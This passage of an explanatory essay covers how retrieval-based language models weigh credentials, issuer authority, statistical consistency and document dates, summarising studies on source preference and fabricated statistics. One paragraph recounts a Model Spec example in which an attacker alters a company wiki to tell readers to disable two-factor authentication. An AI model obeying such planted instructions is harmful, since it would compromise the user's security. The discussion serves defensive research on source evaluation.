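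The Microsoft team suggests that public tools show only high-confidence results and reserve weaker signals for investigators. A label such as "AI-modified" gives a language model as little information as it gives a hurried reader. If a system passes weak signals to the model, it should state how strong they are, and for an edited picture it should include the description of the edits.

### Seals and missing seals

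When InterPARES analysed the parts of an electronic record, it treated a digital signature as functionally equivalent to a medieval sovereign's seal. MacNeil says signatures can support the authentication of a record but are not sufficient to maintain its authenticity over time and across technologies. Authentication is a declaration made at one moment, but a record has to remain authentic through every later move and conversion. The Arizona image file, for example, stayed the same while the means of checking its seal expired.

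A credential, like the electronic seal on the email in Duranti's example, can show where a document came from and whether it was altered, but not whether its content is true. National cybersecurity agencies make this point about C2PA in joint guidance cited by *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, which acknowledges that legitimate signers can sign misleading assertions.

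A missing credential is much weaker evidence than a present one. C2PA advises caution towards any content without credentials, but at current levels of adoption a model following that advice would suspect nearly everything it retrieves, including most official documents. A file may lack credentials because its maker's software does not support them, or because someone took a screenshot or a website removed the metadata. Young and colleagues worry that readers will come to distrust authentic media without provenance, such as footage of human rights abuses filmed by people who have no access to these tools. A retrieval system can avoid this mistake by recording a missing credential as "not checked" rather than "failed". An exception makes sense for an issuer known to sign everything it publishes, because an unsigned document in its name is unusual and should be compared with the official copy.

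## Judging the authority of the issuer

Authority here means the issuer's competence in and responsibility for the particular matter a document addresses, so knowing who issued the document is not enough to decide whether to rely on it. For example, a genuine press release from a ministry of transport is good evidence of what the ministry announced but very poor evidence of how a drug affects the liver.

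### Competent, responsible and close to the facts

Duranti's conditions for believing a record can serve as a test of the issuer. An issuer is competent if its work includes deciding or observing the kind of matter the statement describes. It is responsible if someone there has to answer for mistakes and correct them. It should also have made the statement soon after the events. A harbour master's log entry from the night two ships collided usually deserves more trust than an account in a shipping company's history written ten years later, when memories have faded and the company has a reputation to protect. Promptness is different from currency, because the log entry remains the better evidence of the collision however old it gets. Duranti wrote about offices and their files, so applying her conditions to web pages is again an inference.

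An issuer has authority only on certain subjects. A passport office sets the passport fee and is responsible for the figure it publishes. Its website may also have a page on vaccinations for travellers, which someone copied from the health ministry years ago and nobody at the passport office is qualified to check. A model that judges authority by the site alone will give both pages equal weight.

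An individual can also have more authority than an institution. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Distrust of a Soviet newspaper probably played a part, but Oppenheimer did know nuclear physics. That knowledge would not have been a reason to believe him about the Soviet wheat harvest.

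A model should also consider whether the issuer is deciding something or reporting it. When the passport office states its fee, the figure is correct, barring a misprint, because the office sets it. When the office says that nine in ten applicants get their passports within three weeks, it is reporting on its own performance and has an interest in looking good.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

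Schuster and colleagues tested whether models favour some types of issuer over others by inventing both the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and organisations, which no model could know from training. They then changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location, to an equally plausible value, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions.

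The sources were government agencies in fictional places, newspapers with names like "The Herald" plus an invented town, people with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. Because none of them exists, a model could not use a particular newspaper's or agency's reputation. Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, read two conflicting tables, each with a named source, and answered a question by choosing A or B. Each pair appeared in both orders because models often favour an option for its position.

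A model may lean towards one answer before it sees any source. The researchers' measure of source preference, SP, removes this lean by subtraction:

SP = P(A) with sources named − P(A) without sources

P(A) is the probability the model gives to A divided by the sum of the probabilities it gives to A and B. Suppose table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media account. The calculation below uses made-up probabilities.

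| Condition | Probability of A | Probability of B | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources named | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 |
| Sources named | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |

SP is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, a shift of 20 percentage points towards the registry. The model would have answered A in both conditions, so counting its answers would have missed the effect. A negative SP would mean a shift towards the social media account. The researchers averaged SP over all the pairs.

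Every model preferred information with a named source to information without one. When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either people or social media accounts. However, repeating a claim from a low-ranked source can overturn this ranking.

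All the models also tended to favor the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers, although neither number shows that an issuer is competent or answers for its mistakes. Academic titles made little difference, which surprised the researchers because titles do raise a speaker's credibility among people. Giving titles little weight may be defensible, though, since "Dr" in front of a name doesn't show what field the doctorate is in.

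The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources for each of 13 models). In 139 cases the stated preference went in the same direction as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 it went in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people when resolving conflicts but rated older people as more credible when asked. An operator therefore can't rely on asking a model which sources it will favour.

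In another version of the experiment, the models could also answer "Can't be answered". That is the right reply when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither names a source, yet most models gave it little probability (0.2% for OLMo-2 32B). Qwen2.5 32B, the most cautious model, gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them, but naming the sources hardly changed the probability for most models. Eleven of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources.

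### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single answer letter. The models could not reason step by step, write a qualified answer or search for more evidence. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of testing might give different results. The study used only English-language material, some of it American.

The choice of government agencies also makes the results ambiguous. The researchers matched each agency to the type of entity, so the facts about people came from a civil registry, which is the right authority on dates of birth. The models may have deferred to governments in general or to the right office for the question, and the design can't separate the two. Attributing the same facts to an unrelated agency, such as a fisheries board, would help to do so.

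### Real outlets and their subjects

Language models connect a source's standing to the subject to some extent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 12 models chose the better of two articles that had the same meaning but different sources attached. When recommending readings for a seminar, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics but 51% for groceries.

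Language models judge the authority of issuers unevenly. For papers in computational linguistics, they have ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above a specialist machine translation conference. They have also ranked interdisciplinary journals such as *PNAS* highly in every field. Khan and colleagues suggest that general prestige or unfamiliarity with the specialist venue may explain such cases.

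The subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover everything. The team took coverage of 3,855 events from the news aggregator AllSides, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked the models to choose one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably with the names. An outlet's name is legitimate evidence of its editorial standards, but here it could outweigh the text of the articles, which the models had been given. Smaller models showed weaker preferences than larger ones from the same developer.

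Other studies support this. Schuster and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2025), who report that political bias in source selection strongly influences which news articles models cite. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that, out of ten preselected outlets, ChatGPT and Claude cited mostly the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN. The pattern was less obvious in Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations fell outside the ten. These findings are evidence that models habitually cite certain outlets, but they don't show that those outlets got the facts wrong.

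Models sometimes fail to recognise an issuer under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred "Associated Press Fact Check" in 80% of comparisons, but in only 53% when the source appeared under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model's preference evidently depended on the wording of the name, which an impostor with a convincing name could exploit. The retrieval system should therefore establish who the issuer is and give the model one standard name for it.

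### Newer models in live search

Agents that search the web themselves also show large source preferences. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers to 12 models, several of them released in 2026. To compare websites fairly, the researchers paired search results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. They then rated each website from the outcomes, accounting for which other websites it was compared with.

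Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, for instance, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. The researchers paired results where one met a requirement that the other missed, and counted only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

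Moving a preferred site's name onto another result, with the title and content unchanged, made agents choose that result more often, so the name itself influenced the choice. This preference is not necessarily irrational, because a well-known booking site may offer things the researchers did not score, such as fair refunds. The size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions, since selling hotel rooms is different from stating facts.

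In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to carry out tasks with false documents about health, psychology and economics. The documents contradicted facts the models demonstrably knew, and their styles ranged from a social media post to a scientific article. Only Claude Sonnet 5 became clearly less willing to do the task as the format became more authoritative. The other four mostly did it whatever the format. They were already so willing with casual posts that the experiment could hardly have detected extra deference to a scientific article. Luo and colleagues also changed the style and the apparent type of source together, so the effect of the issuer cannot be separated from that of the style. Neither this study nor the one on live search repeats the comparison between governments, newspapers and individuals, so it remains uncertain how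 recent frontier models rank them.

### Reliability and popularity

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that models had hardly any preference for reliable issuers, though such a preference would be useful. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and measured how much the model changed its answer. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers used a composite of existing ratings for reliability.

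The correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved was 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation for popularity was 0.07, so the models responded slightly more to popularity but barely to either. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Differences in study design may explain much of the apparent contradiction between these tiny effects and the large ones in the other studies. Ashkinaze's team gave the model one source at a time and measured how far it revised its own answer, whereas Khan's and Song's teams presented competing sources. An issuer's name may determine which of two documents a model favors while barely affecting how far a single document shifts its answer.

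The reliability ratings are also open to some doubt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) notes that Media Bias/Fact Check, a widely used rating of news outlets, is contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Ashkinaze's composite depends less on any one rater, but it does not correct for blind spots that raters share. General reliability also differs from authority on a particular question. Many of the questions concerned World Bank statistics, for which the competent issuer is the World Bank or a national statistics office. None of the 132 news sites was a competent issuer of these statistics, so failing to distinguish between the sites is less serious than it appears from the figures.

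### Which instructions help

Telling a model to be fair achieves little. In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news source, and the preference barely changed or even grew. Giving a model a specific criterion worked better. When the team told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in choosing between Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

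Asking a model to rate the source before it updates its answer also helps somewhat. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, this instruction raised the correlation between the source's reliability and the size of the update to 0.09. The models' ratings agreed moderately with the experts' (0.41), and the updates only partly followed the models' own ratings (0.46). Better knowledge of sources would therefore solve only part of the problem, because models also do not fully apply their own judgements.

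Song and colleagues reduced source preferences by supplying details missing from a search result, which suggests that agents fill gaps with assumptions about the website. A prompt that countered those assumptions also reduced the preferences. They also showed that training can create these preferences, because a model learns to use the source as a shortcut when one source usually has the better item in the training examples. Balancing the examples can weaken an existing preference.

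For factual questions, these results suggest instructing the model to name the body that decides or measures the matter before it compares the passages. The model should then state whether each issuer is that body, is reporting what that body said, or has no particular knowledge of the subject. None of the studies tested this instruction, but it gives the model a criterion to apply to the claim instead of a general warning about bias.

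An operator can test whether an issuer's reputation sways the model by swapping the issuers' names on two passages. If neither issuer has authority on the subject, the model should still choose the same passage. If one does, the model should choose whichever passage carries that issuer's name. Another warning sign, which is easier to check for in ordinary logs, is that the model cites the same few outlets on unrelated subjects.

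### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers often use the word "authority" in a different sense. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version ranks instructions by where they come from, starting with the document's own most basic rules, then OpenAI's system messages, the developer of an application and the user. Text from a tool, including any web page the model has fetched, has no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command.

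The ranking determines whether a model should follow instructions on a web page, not whether the page is accurate. Under this rule, a model should not obey a command in an official fee schedule, but it may still use the fee listed there. If a developer treats "no authority" as "not credible", the model could wrongly discount its best source.

One example in the Model Spec involves both meanings of authority. A user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered to tell readers to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should notice that an IT department would not normally issue such instructions, and ask the user to confirm them before acting. The wiki is the right issuer for the subject, and the user has delegated authority to it, but the model still has to consider whether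 the issuer is likely to have written this text. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, for example by adding principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, December 2025).

Anthropic publishes system prompts, the standing instructions that its apps give its Claude models at the start of a conversation. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic uses the published version for current models in some chats with web search turned off. That version therefore does not show what instructions Claude has when it weighs search results.

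### Should models prefer institutions?

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but say that no ranking is perfect for all contexts. The argument for trusting institutions is that they are accountable for what they publish. A statistics office that publishes a wrong figure has procedures for correcting it and a reputation to lose, while someone posting anonymously can delete the account. A model can't investigate every claim, so preferring accountable issuers is a sensible starting point.

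The argument against trusting a source because of the institution that issued it is that institutions can be captured by the industries they regulate and can also make ordinary mistakes. Schuster and colleagues add that institutions often reproduce racial and gender inequalities, so people from marginalised groups may be more credible than the official account, which may keep them from being heard. MacNeil's postmodern critics raised much the same objection to archives.

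Much of this dispute depends on the kind of claim. If lobbyists wrote a pollution limit, it is still the legal limit, and the regulator remains the right source for what the limit is. When the regulator says the limit protects people's health, it is making a claim about the world, and a model should look for measurements by someone without a stake in the result. The case for deferring to an institution is weaker still when the claim concerns its own conduct. If a prison denies that guards beat inmates, it is accountable for its statement but has a strong interest in the denial, and the inmates were closer to the facts. A model should attribute each account to its source and treat neither as settled because of who issued it.

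Academic librarians teach students that authority is constructed and contextual, meaning that communities decide whom to recognise as an authority, and how much authority a source needs depends on the question. In practice, this is more demanding than a fixed ranking because it requires a reason for trusting a particular issuer on a particular subject. For example, a tenants' association may be a good authority on whether the lifts work but a poor one on structural engineering.

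Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences are desirable, but suggest letting users adjust or override them. This would make the preferences visible. It would also let someone who distrusts every health agency set up a model that never relies on one. A system should therefore at least show when a user's setting has excluded the competent issuer.

### Leaving the page to check the source

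When a model doesn't recognise an issuer, reading the issuer's page more closely may not help, because the issuer wrote it. *ReadProbe* (2023) recounts a study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluated websites. The historians and students stayed on the page and read it from top to bottom. The fact-checkers quickly left it and opened new tabs to search for other information, a method called lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached more accurate judgements in less time.

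An agentic model could judge an unfamiliar issuer by looking for information about it from other sources. Suppose the model retrieves a report by an "Institute for River Health" stating that a river is safe for swimming. The model would search for the institute by name, excluding the institute's own website, to learn who runs and funds it and whether the agency responsible for water quality cites its work. If it finds that a chemical company upstream funds the institute, it would search for the agency's own measurements before answering.

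Lateral reading can fail in ways that the experiments on source preference would lead us to expect. A search for an issuer's name may return mainly the issuer's own pages and press releases, and a model that bases its judgement on the issuer's "About us" page has not read laterally. The search may also show only that the issuer is well known, which a model that already favours popular sources may mistake for competence.

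*ReadProbe* is a tool that uses a language model and search to support lateral reading. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing the models themselves. It first has models classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable from memory, then introduces a setup in which they refine their assessments by retrieving outside information and interacting with other models. This setup examines more than lateral reading, because the models also influence one another. The study also concerns an outlet's general reliability, whereas lateral reading would be most useful for establishing whether an issuer is competent on a particular question. Testing that would require conflicting documents whose issuers have different areas of competence.

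## Checking a document's claims instead of its appearance of rigour

A competent organisation can still publish false statements. The NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in artificial intelligence, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each after review by three to five experts. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of them cited works that do not exist, with invented authors, titles or publication details. This happened even though NeurIPS was the right body to judge the research and its reviewers were experts in the AI systems that invent references.

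According to Duranti, a record's reliability also depends on how it was made. An archivist can study the procedures of the office that produced it, but a model usually has only the document's own description of how many people took part, what the researchers calculated and how certain the result is. The model can at least check whether those statements are consistent with each other. The experiments on issuers' names don't show whether models do this, because Schuster and colleagues deliberately made the conflicting facts equally plausible.

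### Do the numbers fit the method?

Suppose an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers. The figure comes from 2,400 accounts, and the analyst gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for the luck of the sample. For a simple random sample, its width is roughly

width = 2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n the number of accounts. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the square root is 0.0088 and the width is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, some 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would take about eight million accounts.

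A wider interval than the formula gives is no cause for alarm, since analysts widen intervals for good reasons, such as comparing several groups of customers at once. A much narrower interval could be legitimate if the 2,400 accounts were nearly all the company's customers, but the analyst should say so.

The check catches mistakes and careless fabrication, but an invented 75% with a properly calculated interval will still pass. For more assurance, a model has to find the underlying data or another measurement.

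### Four sources in a work chat

Pradhan and Goley (2026) used this interval to test whether models check figures when they combine several sources. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which people reported estimates of the same quantity from four sources, and then gave its own estimate. The chats were about customer retention at a company that an investment firm was considering, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of an infection in a county. In the investment chats, the sources were a partner in the firm, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst.

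The analyst presented the estimate in one of six ways.

| Presentation | Example from the investment chats |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A figure from "my churn model" |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing groups |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with an interval of 72% to 78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
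| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical terms that do not fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms and a measure of fit |

The researchers also varied which sources agreed, whether the partner spoke as a senior figure, and whether the messages contained hints of conflicts of interest. This gave 2,304 combinations for each subject, and they ran each one 20 times. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

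The flaws in the other two subjects were harder to spot. The advertising analyst had compared 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of those splits that give a result at least as strong as the observed one, so it can't fall below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003 in some trials and 0.00008 in others. The epidemiologist in the county chats reported a correlation of 0.97, though the researchers calculated that noisy measurements should have capped it at about 0.75.

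Both of these flaws are less clear-cut than the interval. The advertising analyst never says which test produced the p-value. Pradhan and Goley mention published correlations of up to 0.87 for such data, which is above their cap.

### How far the analyst moved the answer

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley defined a Source Preference Index, or SPI:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other three) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other three)

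An SPI of 0 means the model's answer matches the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matches the analyst's figure. Suppose the partner says 45%, the bank 48% and the customer 45%, for an average of 46%, while the analyst says 75%. If the model answers 66%, the SPI is (66 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 20/29, or 0.69.

When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average over a bare claim, while an unsuitable method added very little. The models could therefore distinguish a sensible description of a method from irrelevant jargon. They were much worse at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The fabricated statistics had about 74% of the effect of valid ones, and the overall SPI often barely changed. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. The presentation mattered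 far less when other sources agreed with the analyst.

The hints about conflicts of interest shifted the SPI by only 0.018. Some hints were indirect, such as the one that the bank's analyst had priced the company's earlier funding round, so the models may not have recognised them as conflicts.

The researchers also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for a number. In the investment chats, Opus 4.5 picked the analyst 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% when they included the impossible interval. In the county chats, it picked the epidemiologist 98% of the time with the valid correlation and 100% with the implausible one. Evidently, it could discount a suspicious source only when the flaw was visible in the numbers.

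### Noticing a flaw and using the figure anyway

Pradhan and Goley then showed each model the analyst's message on its own and asked it to check for statistical problems. They also examined the models' written reasoning in the chats, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning OpenAI does not release. Each range below runs from the lowest result among the models to the highest.

| Flaw | Model named it when shown the message alone | Model questioned the figures in the chat | Model still endorsed the source after questioning |
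|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (investment) | 95–100% | 12–29% | 48–77% |
| p-value (advertising) | 0–23% | 1–5% | 84–96% |
| Correlation (infection) | 20–97% | 1–6% | 32–96% |

In one investment chat, OLMo suspected that the analyst had manipulated the statistics but still answered 75%, the analyst's exact figure. In a county chat, Opus 4.5 wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting (a model fitted too closely to its own data), but then gave the same correlation as a reason for weighting that source most heavily.

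Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but fail to use that ability when they combine sources. The results for the interval support this well, but those for the p-value don't, because the models rarely found that flaw even when reviewing the message alone, and a model can't discount an error it can't detect. The questioning rates are also approximate, because another model classified the reasoning and agreed only moderately with a human annotator about what counted as questioning (a kappa of 0.46).

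The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in four of the models and found the same weakness with and without it.

Models can also recognise "spin" in a medical abstract, meaning writing that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify, and still be swayed by it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts containing spin and on neutral rewrites of the same trials. One abstract reports no significant difference in how long two breast cancer treatments held off the disease (p = 0.43), then says the results slightly favour one of them. On average the models recognised spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. Yet spin raised every model's rating of the treatment's benefit, on a scale of 0 to 10, by more than the 0.71 points it had added to human experts' ratings in an earlier study.

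Models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. A retrieval system that summarises passages before the main model reads them could therefore pass on an exaggerated conclusion without the p-value that would have exposed it.

### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside Qwen and OLMo. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones and valid numbers from invalid ones. They tested each probe on a different subject from the one it was trained on, to see whether the model represents soundness in a general way. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

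In the chats, the probes for method scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probes for numbers scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the scores for numbers rose to 0.87 and 0.88.

The researchers describe the signal for invalid numbers as suppressed in the chats, which may be too strong. Their scoring for messages read alone also gives credit to a probe that is consistently wrong, and probes trained on the interval or the p-value tended to get the correlation backwards. So even when messages were read alone, the models had no single signal for invalid numbers. And in OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on investment chats picked out the impossible interval almost perfectly (0.995), perhaps from its unusual digits. It is safer to conclude that these models have a general signal for whether a method sounds proper, but no comparable signal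 for whether the numbers are possible.

Training may explain this, because published statistics are nearly always internally consistent and a model therefore learns little from checking them. Over four stages of OLMo's later training, the SPI gap between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible numbers grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Do instructions help?

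The researchers tried three additions to the models' standing instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, had no meaningful effect. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist for comparing the stated precision with the sample size, comparing correlations with known limits, checking whether the method suited the study, and giving less weight to any source that failed.

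Pradhan and Goley's results for the checklist are more encouraging than their conclusion that instructions produce blanket scepticism. They drew that conclusion because every model that came to trust impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. The table gives the SPI without and with the checklist. The gap is the SPI for valid statistics minus the SPI for impossible ones.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap without checklist | Gap with checklist |
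|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The checklist widened the gap between the influence of valid and impossible statistics in all six models. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed partial discernment, because the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics clearly more than that of valid ones. Valid statistics lost hardly any influence on GPT-5.4, but they lost a meaningful amount on Opus and Sonnet, so an honest analyst would be trusted less too. The checklist backfired with Qwen and OLMo, where impossible statistics ended up with more influence than before.

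The researchers call the checklist deliberately unrealistic because its writer has to know in advance what kinds of flaw to expect. The objection is fair for the item about limits on correlations, which takes specialist knowledge. But comparing an interval with its sample size is routine, and an operator could ask for it without knowing of any particular fabrication. Even the shorter second instruction worked quite well on Opus 4.5, lowering the SPI by 0.24 for impossible statistics, compared with 0.05 for valid ones. It did not help Sonnet 4.5 distinguish between them.

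### Relevance and style in older models

An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), suggested that signs of rigour have little effect on models' answers. The study collected web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. It gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and recorded the model's answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

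The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, while adding an opening line to say the text was about the question raised it substantially. A paragraph's similarity to the question also predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4. The models were from the generation of Llama 2 and the first Claude Instant.

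Pradhan and Goley's results partly change this picture, because newer models found a description of a suitable method very persuasive. The two studies differ in more than the age of the models, though. Wan and colleagues edited full paragraphs and asked for a yes or no, whereas Pradhan and Goley compared short messages and asked for a number. A description of a method also gives a reader some reason to believe the result, so it is more than style. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* reports a related tendency in ratings of news sites, where models confused linguistic form with reliability. None of the features that swayed the models in these studies established that a claim was sound.

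### Examining each source alone

Since models find the impossible interval almost every time they review it alone, the evident remedy is to check each document separately before combining them. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes a similar point of decision, at which an agent weighs the evidence about a claim and its source and then either passes the document on or doesn't. For documents with figures, the procedure could work like this:

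1. The model reads one document without the others and lists each important figure with its sample size, method and stated uncertainty.
2. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, such as the expected width of the interval.
3. The system records each figure as consistent, inconsistent or impossible to check, together with the calculation.
4. When the model combines the documents, a fixed rule keeps inconsistent figures out of the estimate. The document's other claims remain available.

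None of these studies tested the whole procedure on fabricated statistics. Yun and colleagues came closest. They reduced the effect of spin by telling models whether an abstract contained it before asking for an interpretation, sometimes using the model's own earlier verdict as the label. Asking for detection and interpretation together also reduced the effect. But their models read one abstract at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would still help when a model reads competing sources.

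The fixed rule in the fourth step matters because a warning alone may not change a model's decision. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had three models review 50 genuine and 50 fabricated research papers. When the researchers added a mandatory check for fabrication, the share of papers that drew at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures cover genuine and fabricated papers together, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Wan and colleagues similarly found that a model's rating of how convincing a paragraph was on its own was a poor predictor of whether the model would favour that paragraph over a competing one.

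Separate checking can also produce too many false alarms. When Pradhan and Goley instructed models to review claims, every model criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. In Jiang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 84% of the genuine papers when its only task was to detect fabrication. A system should therefore act on a specific failed calculation and ignore general expressions of doubt.

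*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) tested the broader idea of reading sources one by one and combining the results by a fixed rule. Each reading produces a conclusion, a reliability grade, a reason and a reference to the source. On 33 cases, this approach made the system's conclusions more precise but did not clearly improve F1, which also counts the correct conclusions a system misses. None of the cases involved fabricated figures. The rule also gives full weight to any sufficiently long source for which the reading model supplies a grounded explanation, so a well-described study with an impossible interval could easily receive full weight.

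Wu also found a flaw in rules that only count supporting sources. Suppose a reader of a source supports a conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the conclusion starts with a 20% chance of being true. If two out of three sources support it, the probability rises to 39%. If two out of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because the other four sources addressed the conclusion and didn't support it. Such a rule would treat both cases the same. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent and that each one addressed the question, but a retrieved passage is often about something else.

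Reading sources separately can also miss errors that appear only in comparison, as when a press release gives a percentage and the full report gives the number of people behind it. Wu thinks it is better to read the sources together when they are few, similar in quality and uncontested. A system can combine the two approaches by checking the figures separately, then having the model read all the documents together, along with the results of those checks.

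An operator can test the check by taking a document the system already uses, replacing a valid interval with an impossible one and asking the same question again. If the answer still relies on the figure with the same confidence, the check has failed. In ordinary logs, the operator can look for figures that the system flags as suspicious in its reasoning but then uses in its answer without a warning.

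## Deciding whether a document still applies

A genuine document from a competent office, with figures that add up, can still lead to a wrong answer if something changed after it was written. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives two examples. Doctors routinely gave beta-blockers to heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, until later guidance withdrew or narrowed that recommendation. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a judgment that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. The wording of the old guideline and the old judgment is the same as before, so reading them more closely would not reveal the change.

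To judge whether a document is current, a model needs to know which date the question is about and when the document applied, but the retrieved passage may include neither.

### The dates a document can carry

Suppose a shop issues a new refund policy in 2025. The policy can have at least eight dates.

| Date | What it records | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The author finished the text | 2 May |
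| Sent | The shop published it | 10 May |
| Received | A branch office got its copy | 11 May |
| Filed | The branch put the copy in its records | 14 May |
| Revised | Someone last changed the text, perhaps to fix a typo | 20 May |
| Collected | A crawler copied the page | 2 July |
| Effective | The policy began to apply | 1 July |
| Superseded | A later policy replaced it | None yet |

Only the effective date and the date of supersession fix the period of validity. The document applies to a question about time t if

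effective date ≤ t < date of supersession

If the shop abolishes the policy without replacing it, the abolition date takes the place of the supersession date. The time t is the time the question is about. If a customer asks in December what the refund period was in March, t is in March.

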